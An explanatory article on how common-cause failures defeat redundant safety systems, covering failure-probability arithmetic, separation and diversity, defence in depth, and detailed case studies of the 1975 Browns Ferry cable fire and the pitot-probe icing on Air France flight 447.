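# Redundant safety systems defeated by common-cause failures

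## Redundancy, independence and common-cause failure

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one component or system that can do the same safety job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. A nuclear plant keeps several emergency diesel generators in case it loses grid power. An airliner carries several speed sensors. In a hospital, more than one person checks which knee the surgeon is about to operate on. Nuclear engineers use the word *train* for one complete set of equipment that can perform a safety function alone, and a plant usually has two or more.

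Some backups sit idle until something goes wrong. Others run all the time, and a computer compares their outputs. With three sensors, it can follow the majority or the middle value and ignore one that has drifted, which engineers call voting. Both arrangements depend on the backups not failing together, but sometimes one event disables several of them. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through the cables of safety systems and their backups. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes on Air France flight 447, and in 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment at Fukushima Daiichi.

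### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose that a pump fails to start one time in 100, and that a plant installs a second pump just as reliable. The chance that both fail when the plant needs them is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The value of the last term depends on whether the pumps are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If they are, the last term is still 1 in 100, and both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. At the other extreme, if whatever stops the first pump always stops the second, the last term is 1 and both fail together one time in 100, so the second pump adds no protection.

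Real pairs lie somewhere between. If the second pump fails in one out of every ten cases in which the first does, the pair fails one time in 1,000, which is ten times better than a single pump and ten times worse than the independent calculation promised. (The simplest models of joint failure use a share of this kind, the beta factor: the share of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partners.)

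The gap widens as the plant adds pumps. In the table below, each pump still fails one time in 100. In the right-hand column, a single event stops all the pumps, however many there are, once in every 1,000 demands, and the remaining failures are independent.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if fully independent | All fail, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
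| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump is well worth having, but the third and fourth add almost no reliability. Assuming that the pumps fail independently would overstate the four-pump system's reliability by a factor of 100,000.

In the 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that the possibility of common-cause failure, rather than the number of redundant trains, limits overall reliability. ONR also expects the main system for an important safety function to tolerate any single random failure, including one in its supporting services. A design can pass that test and still lose every train to one fire, because the test covers only single random failures.

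### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant components within a short time from a shared cause. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition for an international database of such events at nuclear plants. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, adds that the failures would otherwise count as independent. Older texts often say "common-mode failure". The IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, uses that term only for the narrower case in which the components also fail in the same way, as when two valves both stick shut.

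Backups can be broken for a long time without anyone knowing. The IAEA notes that a failure in a backup may be discovered only in a test, or when the equipment it backs up has already failed. Two generators can therefore share a defect for months while the plant runs normally. To account for this, the ICDE database includes cases in which a shared cause has only degraded two or more components, as well as outright failures, and the relevant time span is normally two inspection periods.

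Most shared causes fall under one of five headings:

- Shared location: two copies of the family photographs, on two hard drives in the same desk, burn in one house fire.
- Shared support system, meaning something that several safety systems need in order to work, such as power, cooling water, cabling or switchgear: a gas boiler with an electric pump and a plug-in heater both go cold in a power cut.
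- Shared design: two phones running the same software both miss the morning alarm because of the same bug.
- Shared maintenance or human error: someone changes the batteries in every smoke alarm in the house and puts them all in backwards.
- An environment outside the range tested: two cars start every morning of an ordinary winter, and neither starts on the first night at −35 °C.

The headings overlap. The speed probes on Air France 447 shared a design and also encountered the same ice. At Fukushima Daiichi, the water reached equipment in shared, low-lying locations, and much of that equipment supplied power to everything else. The headings also differ in practical importance. Chatri and colleagues report that complete common-cause failures, in which every redundant component fails at once, result mainly from human actions in designing or operating the components rather than from manufacturing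 deficiencies.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables two components, whereas in a cascade, the failure of one component causes the other to fail. Two generators that stall on the same contaminated fuel have suffered a common-cause failure. If one generator trips and the other burns out from taking on the whole load, the failure is a cascade. Engineers can stop a cascade by breaking the connection between the machines or by giving each one spare capacity, but neither measure protects against contaminated fuel. ONR asks for protection against both kinds of failure, and in its guidance on cascades it asks for interfaces that keep a failure in less important equipment from spreading to more important equipment.

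The boundary between cascading and common-cause failures is not entirely sharp. The IAEA counts an unintended cascading effect from another failure in the plant among the possible causes of a common-cause failure. For example, a pipe that bursts because a valve failed can flood two pumps at once. The flood is then part of a cascade that began with the valve, as well as the common cause of both pump failures.

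### Separation and diversity

One of the two standard remedies is separation, which ONR calls segregation. Engineers put redundant equipment in different places or behind barriers, so that one fire or flood cannot reach all of it. The fire rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1980, after the Browns Ferry fire, allow either method. Lochbaum, who worked at Browns Ferry from 1980, explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) that a plant can run the cables for a safety system far enough from the cables for its backup that a single fire is unlikely to damage both. It can also run them close together if it encases at least one set in fire-retardant material rated to last longer than the fire.

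Physical separation does not protect redundant equipment from flaws it shares. Identical pumps in two buildings have the same design error, and a technician who misreads the procedure in the first building may well misread it in the second. Two well-separated trains may also draw on one power supply. Some hazards can also span the distance between trains. Two rooms at opposite ends of a basement are far enough apart that a small fire would not reach both, but a flood would.

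Diversity means doing the same safety job with different designs, manufacturers or working principles, so that one design flaw does not defeat every backup. The IAEA lists operating conditions, working principle, design team, equipment size and manufacturer among the attributes that can differ. It gives the example of a protective system that trips on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit, so that a fault in measuring one leaves the other trip working. ONR expects civil reactors to have at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems, each able to complete the shutdown by itself.

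A backup with a different design adds less protection than one might expect if its surroundings and maintenance are the same. In calculating risk, the NRC pools the failure data for emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers, and it advises analysts to put redundant components that use the same data into one common-cause group. The NRC accepts that this may overstate the risk when the designs differ significantly, but notes that the machines will probably still share other things, such as a similar environment and common maintenance practices. One fire can destroy two quite different generators in the same room. If two design teams rely on the same underestimate of the highest possible flood, a higher flood will submerge both of their machines.

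The remedies cover different causes, so a plant needs both. If they still fall short of the reliability the plant must demonstrate, ONR asks for further independent safety measures to perform the function.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Redundancy provides several ways of doing one job, while defence in depth provides successive layers of protection, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The IAEA describes five levels for a nuclear plant. The first prevents departures from normal operation, and the second detects and corrects those that still occur. The third keeps an accident from damaging the reactor core. If it fails, the fourth limits the accident and prevents a large release of radioactive material, and the fifth reduces the harm from any material that escapes. A plant can also have redundant trains within a level.

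The IAEA treats the independent effectiveness of the levels as a necessary element of defence in depth, for much the same reason that the pump calculation needed independent pumps. Emergency cooling and the instruments operators rely on in a severe accident may belong to different levels, but a fire in one room threatens both if their cables run through it. Lochbaum draws this lesson from Browns Ferry, where one common cause defeated many of the barriers that protected the reactor cores.

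In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason gives the best-known picture of layered protection, comparing each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The layers may be physical barriers, alarms, people or procedures, and every one has holes that continually open, shut and move. A hole in one slice does not usually cause harm, but when the holes in many slices momentarily line up, a hazard can pass through them all and hurt people.

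The protection therefore depends on the holes not lining up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 paper on the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random and harm that occurs when they happen to align. On that reading, the layers are independent and one may multiply their failure rates. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in its *Swiss Cheese Model* that the picture may give the impression that the holes are independent when they are not.

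AHRQ's example is surgery on the wrong side of the body. A hospital might have three protections: a convention for marking left and right on X-ray films, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second check of the records and the mark in the operating room. If a patient arrives unconscious in an emergency, a hurried technologist may mislabel the film. The surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, where the site is signed in a rush or not at all. The emergency weakens all three checks at once, so a mistake is far more likely than one would expect from their ordinary failure rates. AHRQ considers such combinations of failures distressingly common in health care.

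Little in Reason's own text supports the random reading. He writes that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and managers have left in it, sometimes years earlier. Understaffing is one of his examples, and a single staffing decision could open holes in several slices. An active failure can do the same. In Reason's account, the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems.

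The Swiss cheese model is better known than these qualifications. Larouzée (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, describes it as one of the most popular models among practitioners and safety scientists, and as a widely criticised one. He also notes that Reason published many other versions of his accident model in the ten years before the cheese appeared, so equating "Reason's model" with the cheese is something of a simplification. TheLPicture illustrates well why several imperfect layers are better than one, but it gives no way to work out how much better, since that depends on how the holes are related.

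### What different kinds of evidence can show

Accident investigations can show which cause reached which backup, in what order, and what the designers had overlooked, but not how often backups fail together. When one pump fails and the second starts as intended, there is usually no public inquiry. Three accidents, or thirty, therefore give a count of failures without the number of occasions on which failure was possible. Reason writes that "successful outcomes rarely call attention to themselves" and remarks on a similar imbalance in safety research generally, where researchers know more about what causes accidents than about how best to avoid them.

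Operating records can be used to estimate the rate of common-cause events if they also cover years without any events. The ICDE database records how many similar components each plant had under observation and for how long. Chatri and colleagues put the frequency at about one event per hundred years for each group of components, including events in which equipment was degraded. Mathematical models can turn these counts into estimates for a particular system if it resembles those in the records.

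Experiments can test independence directly, because the researcher decides what the supposed backups share and gives each the same cases. Organisational studies can show why people trusted a redundant system and how the extra layers changed their behaviour, though they seldom quantify the effect. Developers of AI systems also rely on layers of protection. Analysis can identify conditions under which several of these layers might fail together, and measurement can show how often different models make errors on the same cases, at least for the models and cases tested.

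## The Browns Ferry cable fire, 1975

On 22 March 1975, two reactors at the Browns Ferry plant in northern Alabama were running at full power. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that owned the plant, was still building a third. The cable spreading room was beneath the control room for Units 1 and 2. Cables from the control panels fanned out there and passed through holes in the walls to pumps, valves and instruments around the plant.

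### A candle at a hole in the wall

One of the holes led into the Unit 1 reactor building, where the plant kept the air pressure slightly lower so that air would leak in rather than out. Workers had broken the seal around the cables to add more for a design change, and on the day of the fire they were resealing the hole. They were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for draughts before installing the permanent one, according to *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), which the NRC sent to other plants 12 days after the fire.

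The gap measured about 2 by 4 inches. *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), an article for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, quotes the official investigations at length, including the account of the electrical inspector who held the candle. He had stuffed the gap with polyurethane foam, and when he checked it again the draught sucked the candle flame into the hole and set the foam smouldering. He tried to knock the fire out with a torch, then smother it with rags. The discharge from a carbon dioxide extinguisher blew straight through the hole, and two dry chemical extinguishers also failed.

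The draught carried the fire and the contents of the extinguishers into the reactor building. In the spreading room, only the few feet of cable nearest the hole burned. The workers there apparently did not realise that the fire was spreading on the other side of the wall, and nobody did until it had badly damaged the control cables for both reactors. About 15 minutes passed before anyone reported the fire, and then confusion over which telephone number to ring delayed the alarm.

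### Both divisions at once

Browns Ferry's safety equipment formed two redundant trains, Division I and Division II. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both unexpectedly failed during the fire.

Most of the damage was in a part of the reactor building, roughly 40 by 20 feet (12 by 6 metres), where many cables ran close together. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) lists 1,611 cables as damaged or assumed damaged. According to *40th Anniversary of Browns Ferry fire signals US reactors still vulnerable*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, these cables ran in 26 trays (open racks) and 117 conduits (closed metal tubes), and 628 of them were safety-related. The NRC staff considered the loss of redundant safety equipment the most significant aspect of the damage.

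As the cable insulation burned away, bare wires touched one another and the metal around them. A wire touching a cable tray may blow a fuse and shut off its circuit, while a live wire touching another wire can feed current into a circuit that should be off and start a machine that nobody has switched on. TVA pointed out that fuses and circuit breakers protected the equipment from such faults, but the NRC staff would not fully rely on them and required electrical tests of everything that might have received abnormal power.

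Wiring with no safety function of its own can spread a fault in the same way. A lamp on a control panel only shows whether a pump is running, but its wires may connect to the pump's control circuit. If designers treat the lamp's cable as unimportant and run it beside cables from the other division, a fire there can disrupt the pump even though the pump's own cables run elsewhere.

At 12:40 pm, 20 minutes after the foam caught fire, all the emergency cooling pumps on Unit 1 started by themselves. The operator stopped the ones he thought unnecessary, and they started again. Lights on the panels brightened, dimmed and went out. The table below combines Comey's account with the times in a later NRC file, *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*.

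| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:51 pm | Operator shuts down the reactor | Still running |
| From about 12:55 pm | Loses normal feedwater, core spray, low-pressure emergency cooling, the reactor core isolation cooling pump and most instruments | Warning lights come on |
| 1:00 pm | Main steam valves close | Operator shuts down the reactor |
| 1:20 pm | Crew opens relief valves to lower the pressure | Crew loses control of the relief valves until 2:15 pm |
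| 1:35 to 4:35 pm | Crew cools the core with improvised equipment | One part of low-pressure emergency cooling fails on and off; two other parts have already failed |
| 1:45 pm | As above | Loses high-pressure emergency cooling |
| About 6:00 pm | Crew loses control of the last four relief valves | Under control |
| 9:50 pm | Crew regains control of the relief valves | Under control |

The fire also disabled high-pressure emergency cooling on Unit 1, leaving that reactor with no emergency core cooling system. Unit 2 lost most of its emergency core cooling. At 2:43 pm, one of the plant's four diesel generators failed.

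### Keeping water on the Unit 1 core

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Unless fresh water replaces what boils away, the water level eventually drops below the top of the fuel, which can then melt. On Unit 1, steam could no longer reach the turbine condenser or drive the normal feedwater pumps. The only pump still delivering water at full reactor pressure was a small one that normally supplies the control rod drives. It could not hold the water level, and the operator later recalled knowing this by about 1:30 pm.

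The crew could still control four of the reactor's 11 relief valves. They opened these to release steam into a large pool of water, which lowered the reactor's pressure from 1,020 pounds per square inch to below 350. At that pressure, a condensate booster pump could force water into the reactor. Pumps of this kind normally help return condensed steam from the turbine, and nobody counted them as emergency cooling.

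The plan depended on keeping the pressure low. At about 6 pm, the relief valves closed when they lost the compressed air that operated them. The pressure rose until the booster pump could no longer deliver water, so the control rod drive pump was again the only supply. The crew took nearly four hours to regain control of the valves and another half hour to bring the pressure down. Accounts of when Unit 1 returned to normal shutdown cooling range from 4:00 to 9:10 the next morning.

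Unit 2 was easier to manage because the fire had done much less damage to its equipment. The reactor core isolation cooling system, which uses a steam-driven pump, supplied it with water for the first hour. The crew later used booster pumps there too.

### Why the fire burned for seven hours

Plant staff fought the blaze as an electrical fire, with carbon dioxide and dry chemicals. Water conducts electricity, so firefighters normally keep it off live equipment. The fire chief of nearby Athens, whose crew had arrived by about 1:30 pm, recommended water all afternoon. In the statement that Comey quotes, he said that carbon dioxide and powder could put out flames but could not cool the hot wires enough to stop them from reigniting. The plant superintendent consulted others by telephone and kept to the original method until the evening. Once he agreed to use water, his men put the fire out in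 about 20 minutes. Nuclear Engineering International says it was out at 7:45 pm.

Electricians had deliberately switched off the power to the carbon dioxide fire-suppression system in the spreading room, and a metal plate left over from construction blocked its manual control. When a shift engineer finally got the system working, it drove smoke up into the control room.

The delay also hindered efforts to cool the reactor. From about 2 pm, workers tried to reach valves in the reactor building that they could turn by hand to restore normal cooling. Smoke filled the building, and each tank of breathing air lasted 18 minutes, which was not long enough to reach the valves and return. One team tried three times and failed. The equipment might still have worked, but the fire had disabled its remote controls and filled the building with smoke that kept workers from reaching it.

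The NRC told other plants in its April bulletin that even a fire in electrical equipment may need water if it is intense enough.

### How close the core came to damage

The NRC's file puts the lowest water level at 1.22 metres (48 inches) above the fuel, compared with a normal 5.08 metres. *The Browns Ferry Fire* (Touran, 2022) gives 43 inches and estimates that the water would have fallen below the top of the core in about another hour. The fuel did not melt, and neither TVA nor the NRC found any significant release of radiation.

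The NRC staff wrote in 1976 that adequate cooling "was always available". That is hard to reconcile with the operator's fear of uncovering the core, unless "available" includes equipment that the crew had not yet connected or did not know they could use. The NRC file quotes a journal article that lists several such options. One was to supply Unit 1 with water from Unit 2's control rod drive pump and a spare pump that the units shared. According to Comey, the spare was out of order and the operators did not know they could use the Unit 2 pump. NRC analysts concluded in 1975 that an extra pump of this kind could not have supplied enough water.

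Those analysts were finishing the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, an early attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. In the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), they estimated the chance that the fire would have melted the Unit 1 core. The most dangerous period was when control of the relief valves had failed, or might have. With the pressure high, the crew would have had about two hours to fix the valves or find more high-pressure water. The analysts estimated the chance that each remedy would fail:

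- The crew fails to restore the reactor core isolation cooling pump, by fitting a section of pipe and bringing steam from another boiler: 0.4.
- The crew fails to open a bypass that would roughly double the flow from the control rod drive pump: 0.3.
- The crew fails to restore power to the standby liquid control pumps, another possible source of water: 0.4.
- The relief valves fail and the crew does not repair them in time: 0.06.

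They then multiplied the four numbers:

$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.06 \approx 0.003$$

This is about 1 in 300. Assuming that repairs took 50% longer raised the estimate to about 1 in 100, and assuming faster repairs lowered it to 1 in 2,500.

The calculation treats the remedies as independent, which is an odd assumption for a common-cause failure. The analysts reasoned that the plant had enough people to attempt several repairs at once. But those people would have been working in the same emergency, with too few breathing sets and a telephone system that had stopped carrying calls out of the control room. If a single obstacle had tended to defeat all three ways of adding water, the chance that they all failed could have been as high as 0.3, the probability of the least likely failure. Multiplying by 0.06 for the relief valves gives 0.018, or about 1 in 56, six times the analysts'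 figure.

A later NRC programme produced a far higher estimate. It reviews operating events and calculates how likely each was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the Browns Ferry fire a probability of 0.4, the highest on its list of significant near-accidents. The list leaves out Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged. The NRC cautions that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk of some events.

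The two estimates, 1 in 300 and 2 in 5, differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of the gap probably depends on how much credit an analyst gives to improvised repairs. The lower estimate relies heavily on repairs that the crew never had to complete, so it is weak evidence that the core was safe. The higher estimate comes from a cruder method. It is reasonable to call the fire a serious near miss, but the evidence does not support a precise probability.

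### The separation rules before the fire

US regulators already had a fire rule when Browns Ferry was built, but it was very general. General Design Criterion 3 dates from February 1971, according to the NRC's 2009 history, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*. It required designers to place safety equipment so as to minimise "the probability and effect of fires and explosions", consistent with other safety requirements, and called for noncombustible materials wherever practical. The passage the history quotes sets no distance between cables.

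In 1974, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published more specific guidance in IEEE 384-1974, a standard for the independence of Class 1E equipment and circuits, the electrical equipment that a plant needs for safety. Regulatory Guide 1.75, dated February 1974, explained how to comply with it.

Both came too late for the design of Browns Ferry. The plant received its construction permit in 1966, and regulators reviewed its operating licence between 1970 and 1972. Four days after the fire, the NRC set up a special review group chaired by Stephen Hanauer. In the group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (NUREG-0050), Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) wrote that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident when regulators approved the plant.

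The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* describes a substandard cable arrangement at the plant that was discovered a year and a day before the fire but that nobody had corrected.

### Twenty feet or a fire barrier

TVA took about a year and a half to repair the cables. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Proposed Restoration and Operational Testing of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1976) counts 9,500 conductors involved (one cable can contain many), of which TVA replaced 45% entirely. TVA replaced damaged cables in the main safety systems from end to end, but spliced some of the others. It also coated cables with a fire retardant, added smoke and heat detectors, and planned water sprays for critical places. The NRC staff required better isolation between redundant circuits, by distance or barriers.

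Collins and colleagues recommended a balanced approach for the rest of the industry that took account of each plant's design, and did not think every plant needed every change. The NRC issued new fire guidance in May 1976 and a version for older plants in February 1977. In November 1980 it adopted binding rules, including Appendix R, for plants operating before 1 January 1979. Owners had to show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive a fire in any area of the plant.

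Where redundant cables or equipment share a fire area, Appendix R offers three main ways to protect them. The NIRS's *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, from the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, summarises them:

1. A barrier that can withstand fire for three hours.
2. A one-hour barrier, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression.
3. A gap of at least 20 feet (6 metres) with nothing combustible in it, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

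The conditions attached to the 20-foot gap are important because the area that burned at Browns Ferry was twice that length and full of cable, which can carry a fire across any distance. The rules also cover "associated circuits", whose failure could stop a redundant train from working or make it operate wrongly. These include wiring that has no safety function itself, such as a lamp circuit.

### Later compliance and the present rules

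Three decades later, Browns Ferry still did not fully meet the separation rules. Extracts from an April 2007 NRC evaluation, published by NIRS, show that the plant was relying on manual actions in some areas where Appendix R required separation. A manual action means sending a worker to operate equipment by hand if its cable burns, instead of protecting the cable. NIRS argues that TVA never submitted its plans for these actions to the legally required exemption review. The method may work well if the route is clear and the worker has time, but smoke defeated this kind of attempt in 1975.

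*Fission Stories #98* (Lochbaum, 2012) reports that the NRC later gave TVA another year to comply. The Project On Government Oversight's *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation* reports that the NRC also fined Browns Ferry $140,000 over its fire patrols.

In the 1980s many other plants installed a barrier called Thermo-Lag 330-1 to shield cables from fire. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, documented problems with it. Because so many plants used the same product, a flaw in it could weaken the separation between trains at all of them.

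US plants can now either keep to the prescribed barriers and distances or adopt NFPA 805, a fire standard that lets owners use calculations of fire risk to decide what protection each area needs. Using these calculations can direct effort to the rooms where the risk is greatest, but it also makes safety depend more on the quality of the risk model, including its assumptions about what one fire can reach.

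### From one fire to a rate

The Browns Ferry fire showed that a small fire could disable both divisions of a licensed plant. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, but analysts needed a figure. In the 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study, they had considered large electrical fires without calculating the risk, and judged that features such as cable separation made a large release of radioactivity unlikely. After the fire, the US Environmental Protection Agency pressed them about the missing calculation, and they added one.

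US reactors had by then operated for a total of about 200 years and had one such fire, so the NRC analysts estimated the rate at 1 in 200 per reactor-year. Multiplying this by their estimated 0.003 chance of a core melt in such a fire gave roughly 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, about a fifth of the risk from all the other causes in the study. They acknowledged that the result might apply only to the sequence of events at Browns Ferry.

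Even the estimate of 1 in 200 is uncertain, because it rests on one fire, and a second in the same period would have doubled it. If such fires happen independently and at a constant rate, one fire in 200 reactor-years is consistent, at 90% confidence, with any true rate between about 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 42 reactor-years.

The NRC expects a typical plant to have three or four significant fires in its lifetime, but Browns Ferry was the only fire on its list of significant near-accidents since 1969 that burned through the cables of redundant safety systems. Even so, Lochbaum quotes the NRC as attributing about half of the risk of core damage to accidents that begin with fire. As of July 2024, most of the NRC's standard risk models for individual plants did not include fires inside the plant. When analysts assess an event at one of those plants, they have to estimate the contribution from fire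 separately, often without an exact number.

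## Iced speed probes on Air France 447, 2009

At Browns Ferry, one fire could reach the cables of both safety divisions because they ran close together. The speed probes on Air France flight 447 were better protected from each other's faults, since each had its own heater control and computer. All three still failed within a few seconds because the aircraft flew into a cloud of ice crystals.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board. Recovering the flight recorders from the seabed, 3,900 metres down, took 23 months. The fullest account of what they contained is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency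 that investigates air accidents. Its times are in UTC.

### How a pitot probe measures speed

A pitot probe is a small tube pointing into the oncoming air. The air comes to a stop inside it, so the pressure there (the total pressure, $P_t$) is higher than the pressure of the undisturbed air outside (the static pressure, $P_s$), which other sensors measure. The faster the aircraft flies, the larger the gap. For an airliner, the standard relation is

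$$\frac{P_t}{P_s} = (1 + 0.2M^2)^{3.5}$$

where $M$ is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8, close to the A330's cruising speed, the total pressure is about 52% above the static pressure. At Mach 0.3 it is only about 6% above.

Ice in the tube lowers the measured total pressure towards the static pressure, so the computer calculates a low speed even though the aircraft has not slowed down. In an example from BEA, an A330 is flying at Mach 0.8 but its blocked probe indicates Mach 0.3, and the displayed airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97. The computer also uses the Mach number to calculate other values, so the altitude reads about 300 feet too low, the outside temperature reads 23 degrees too high, and a 30-knot headwind reads as a 249-knot tailwind.

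### Three probes and a fourth display

The A330 has three pitot probes, known as the captain's, the first officer's and the standby probe. Each feeds a separate air data computer and has its own heating controller. BEA says that the three systems for calculating speed function independently of each other and that the three heating controllers are also independent. It found no malfunction in any of the controllers.

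The description is fair for equipment faults. A burnt-out heater or a faulty computer affects one channel and leaves the other two working. But the probes were the same model and met the same air, so the description does not hold in weather that the model cannot handle.

The cockpit also has a fourth speed display, on a standby instrument. It takes its air pressures from the same sensors as the third computer, so it did not give the pilots a fourth source of speed data.

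### How the computers vote

Voting is meant to stop one bad probe from misleading the aircraft. BEA cites the 1996 crash of a Birgenair Boeing 757, which took off from the Dominican Republic with one probe blocked, probably by insects. The captain's speed display read far too high during the climb. In response, the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced thrust, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, although the copilot's speed display had been working at takeoff.

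The A330's flight control computers compare all three speeds instead:

1. Normally they use the median, the middle of the three values.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two then differ too much from each other, they reject both. The flight controls switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.

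A separate check also switches the controls to alternate law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. It is meant to detect several probes icing up at once.

Suppose the aircraft is really flying at 272 knots. The readings below are invented, but the computers would apply the rules above to them.

| Three readings (knots) | What the computers do | Speed used |
|---|---|---|
| 272, 270, 97 | Reject 97 and average the others | 271 |
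| 272, 184, 180 | Reject 272 and average the others | 182 |
| 272, 190, 97 | Find no two that agree | None |

In the second row, two iced probes outvote the correct one, and the computers use a speed 90 knots too low. The sudden-drop check would detect this if the two probes iced quickly, because the median would fall from 272 to 184 knots within a second. It would not trigger if their readings fell more slowly, by 20 knots each second. The third row is safer than the second because the computers at least stop using the speeds.

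Two faulty probes can form a majority only if they are wrong at the same time and by a similar amount. This is more likely with identical probes in the same ice than with independent probes.

Something close to the second row has happened in service. BEA studied 13 events in which A330s or the related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In seven, an autopilot was back in use before the event ended. In two of those seven, it came back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. The computers that run the autopilot need only two valid sets of air data, and they test validity by comparing the sets. Both flights survived, but BEA warned that an autopilot relying on such speeds could move the control surfaces in ways that did not suit the aircraft's real speed.

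### All three probes within four seconds

Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but some enter the tube, where the heater melts them and the water leaves through drain holes. If crystals enter faster than the heater and drains can remove them, they pile up and block the tube. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two, once the air contains fewer crystals.

BEA reconstructed the sequence on flight 447 from the flight recorder and from the memories of two computers recovered from the seabed.

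| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:03.5 to 2:10:05 | First officer's speed falls |
| 2:10:04 to 2:10:05 | Captain's speed falls for less than a second; autopilot disconnects and controls switch to alternate law |
| 2:10:07 to 2:10:10 | Standby speed falls; automatic thrust control disconnects |
| About 2:10:08 | Captain's speed falls again |
| 2:10:14 | Standby speed falls again |
| About 2:10:36 | Captain's speed is correct again |
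| 2:10:46 at the latest | First officer's probe is clear for good |
| About 2:11:06 | Standby speed is correct again |

The third probe began to fail within four seconds of the first, and all three had recovered about a minute later. The computers quickly detected the sudden drop in measured speed, stopped using the speed readings and returned control to the pilots, as their designers intended.

The cockpit's warning screen did not show that the measured speeds disagreed. It listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and the list changed quickly as new messages arrived. Even so, one copilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

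The copilot in the left seat then switched the right-hand display from the second air data computer to the third, a sensible way to deal with one faulty channel. But the second probe was about to clear and the standby probe cleared last, so according to BEA the switch prolonged the false reading in front of the pilot who was flying.

### The stall and the stall warning

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02, and the copilot in the right seat was flying. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right. He corrected the roll with large sidestick movements and also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

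A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). In normal law, the A330's computers keep the angle below that point, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes this protection and leaves only a warning. The continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots typically learned this response for stall warnings at low altitude. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at more than 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up.

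The stall warning also depended on airspeed, because the angle of attack at which it sounds rises when the measured Mach number is low. In the first 15 seconds, the warning stopped at moments when it should have continued. The BEA thinks all three iced probes were then giving very low speeds, which had raised the threshold to about 10 degrees.

The probes later cleared, but the stall caused very low speed readings. When all three speed readings were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the angle-of-attack readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

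Airspeed was therefore a support system, like power at a nuclear plant. The autopilot, automatic thrust, stall protection and stall warning all needed it. Three channels made losing it less likely, but icing in one cloud could still interrupt it and weaken several protections at once.

### Tests for a different kind of ice

European certification rules required manufacturers to protect pitot probes against icing, but the standard conditions, in Appendix C of the JAR 25 code, concerned supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing point and freezes on contact. The more extreme of the two sets of conditions reached 30,000 feet and −40 °C. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet, in air of roughly −43 °C, and probably encountered ice crystals instead of droplets.

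Airbus tested probes for icing beyond what the rules required, and the probes on flight 447 had passed. BEA describes 26 tests, ten covering Appendix C and 16 covering other conditions, including ice crystals, mixtures of crystals and supercooled water, and rain. For the Appendix C tests, engineers lowered the heater voltage, increased the amount of water to allow for the probe's position on the aircraft, and then doubled that amount as a safety margin.

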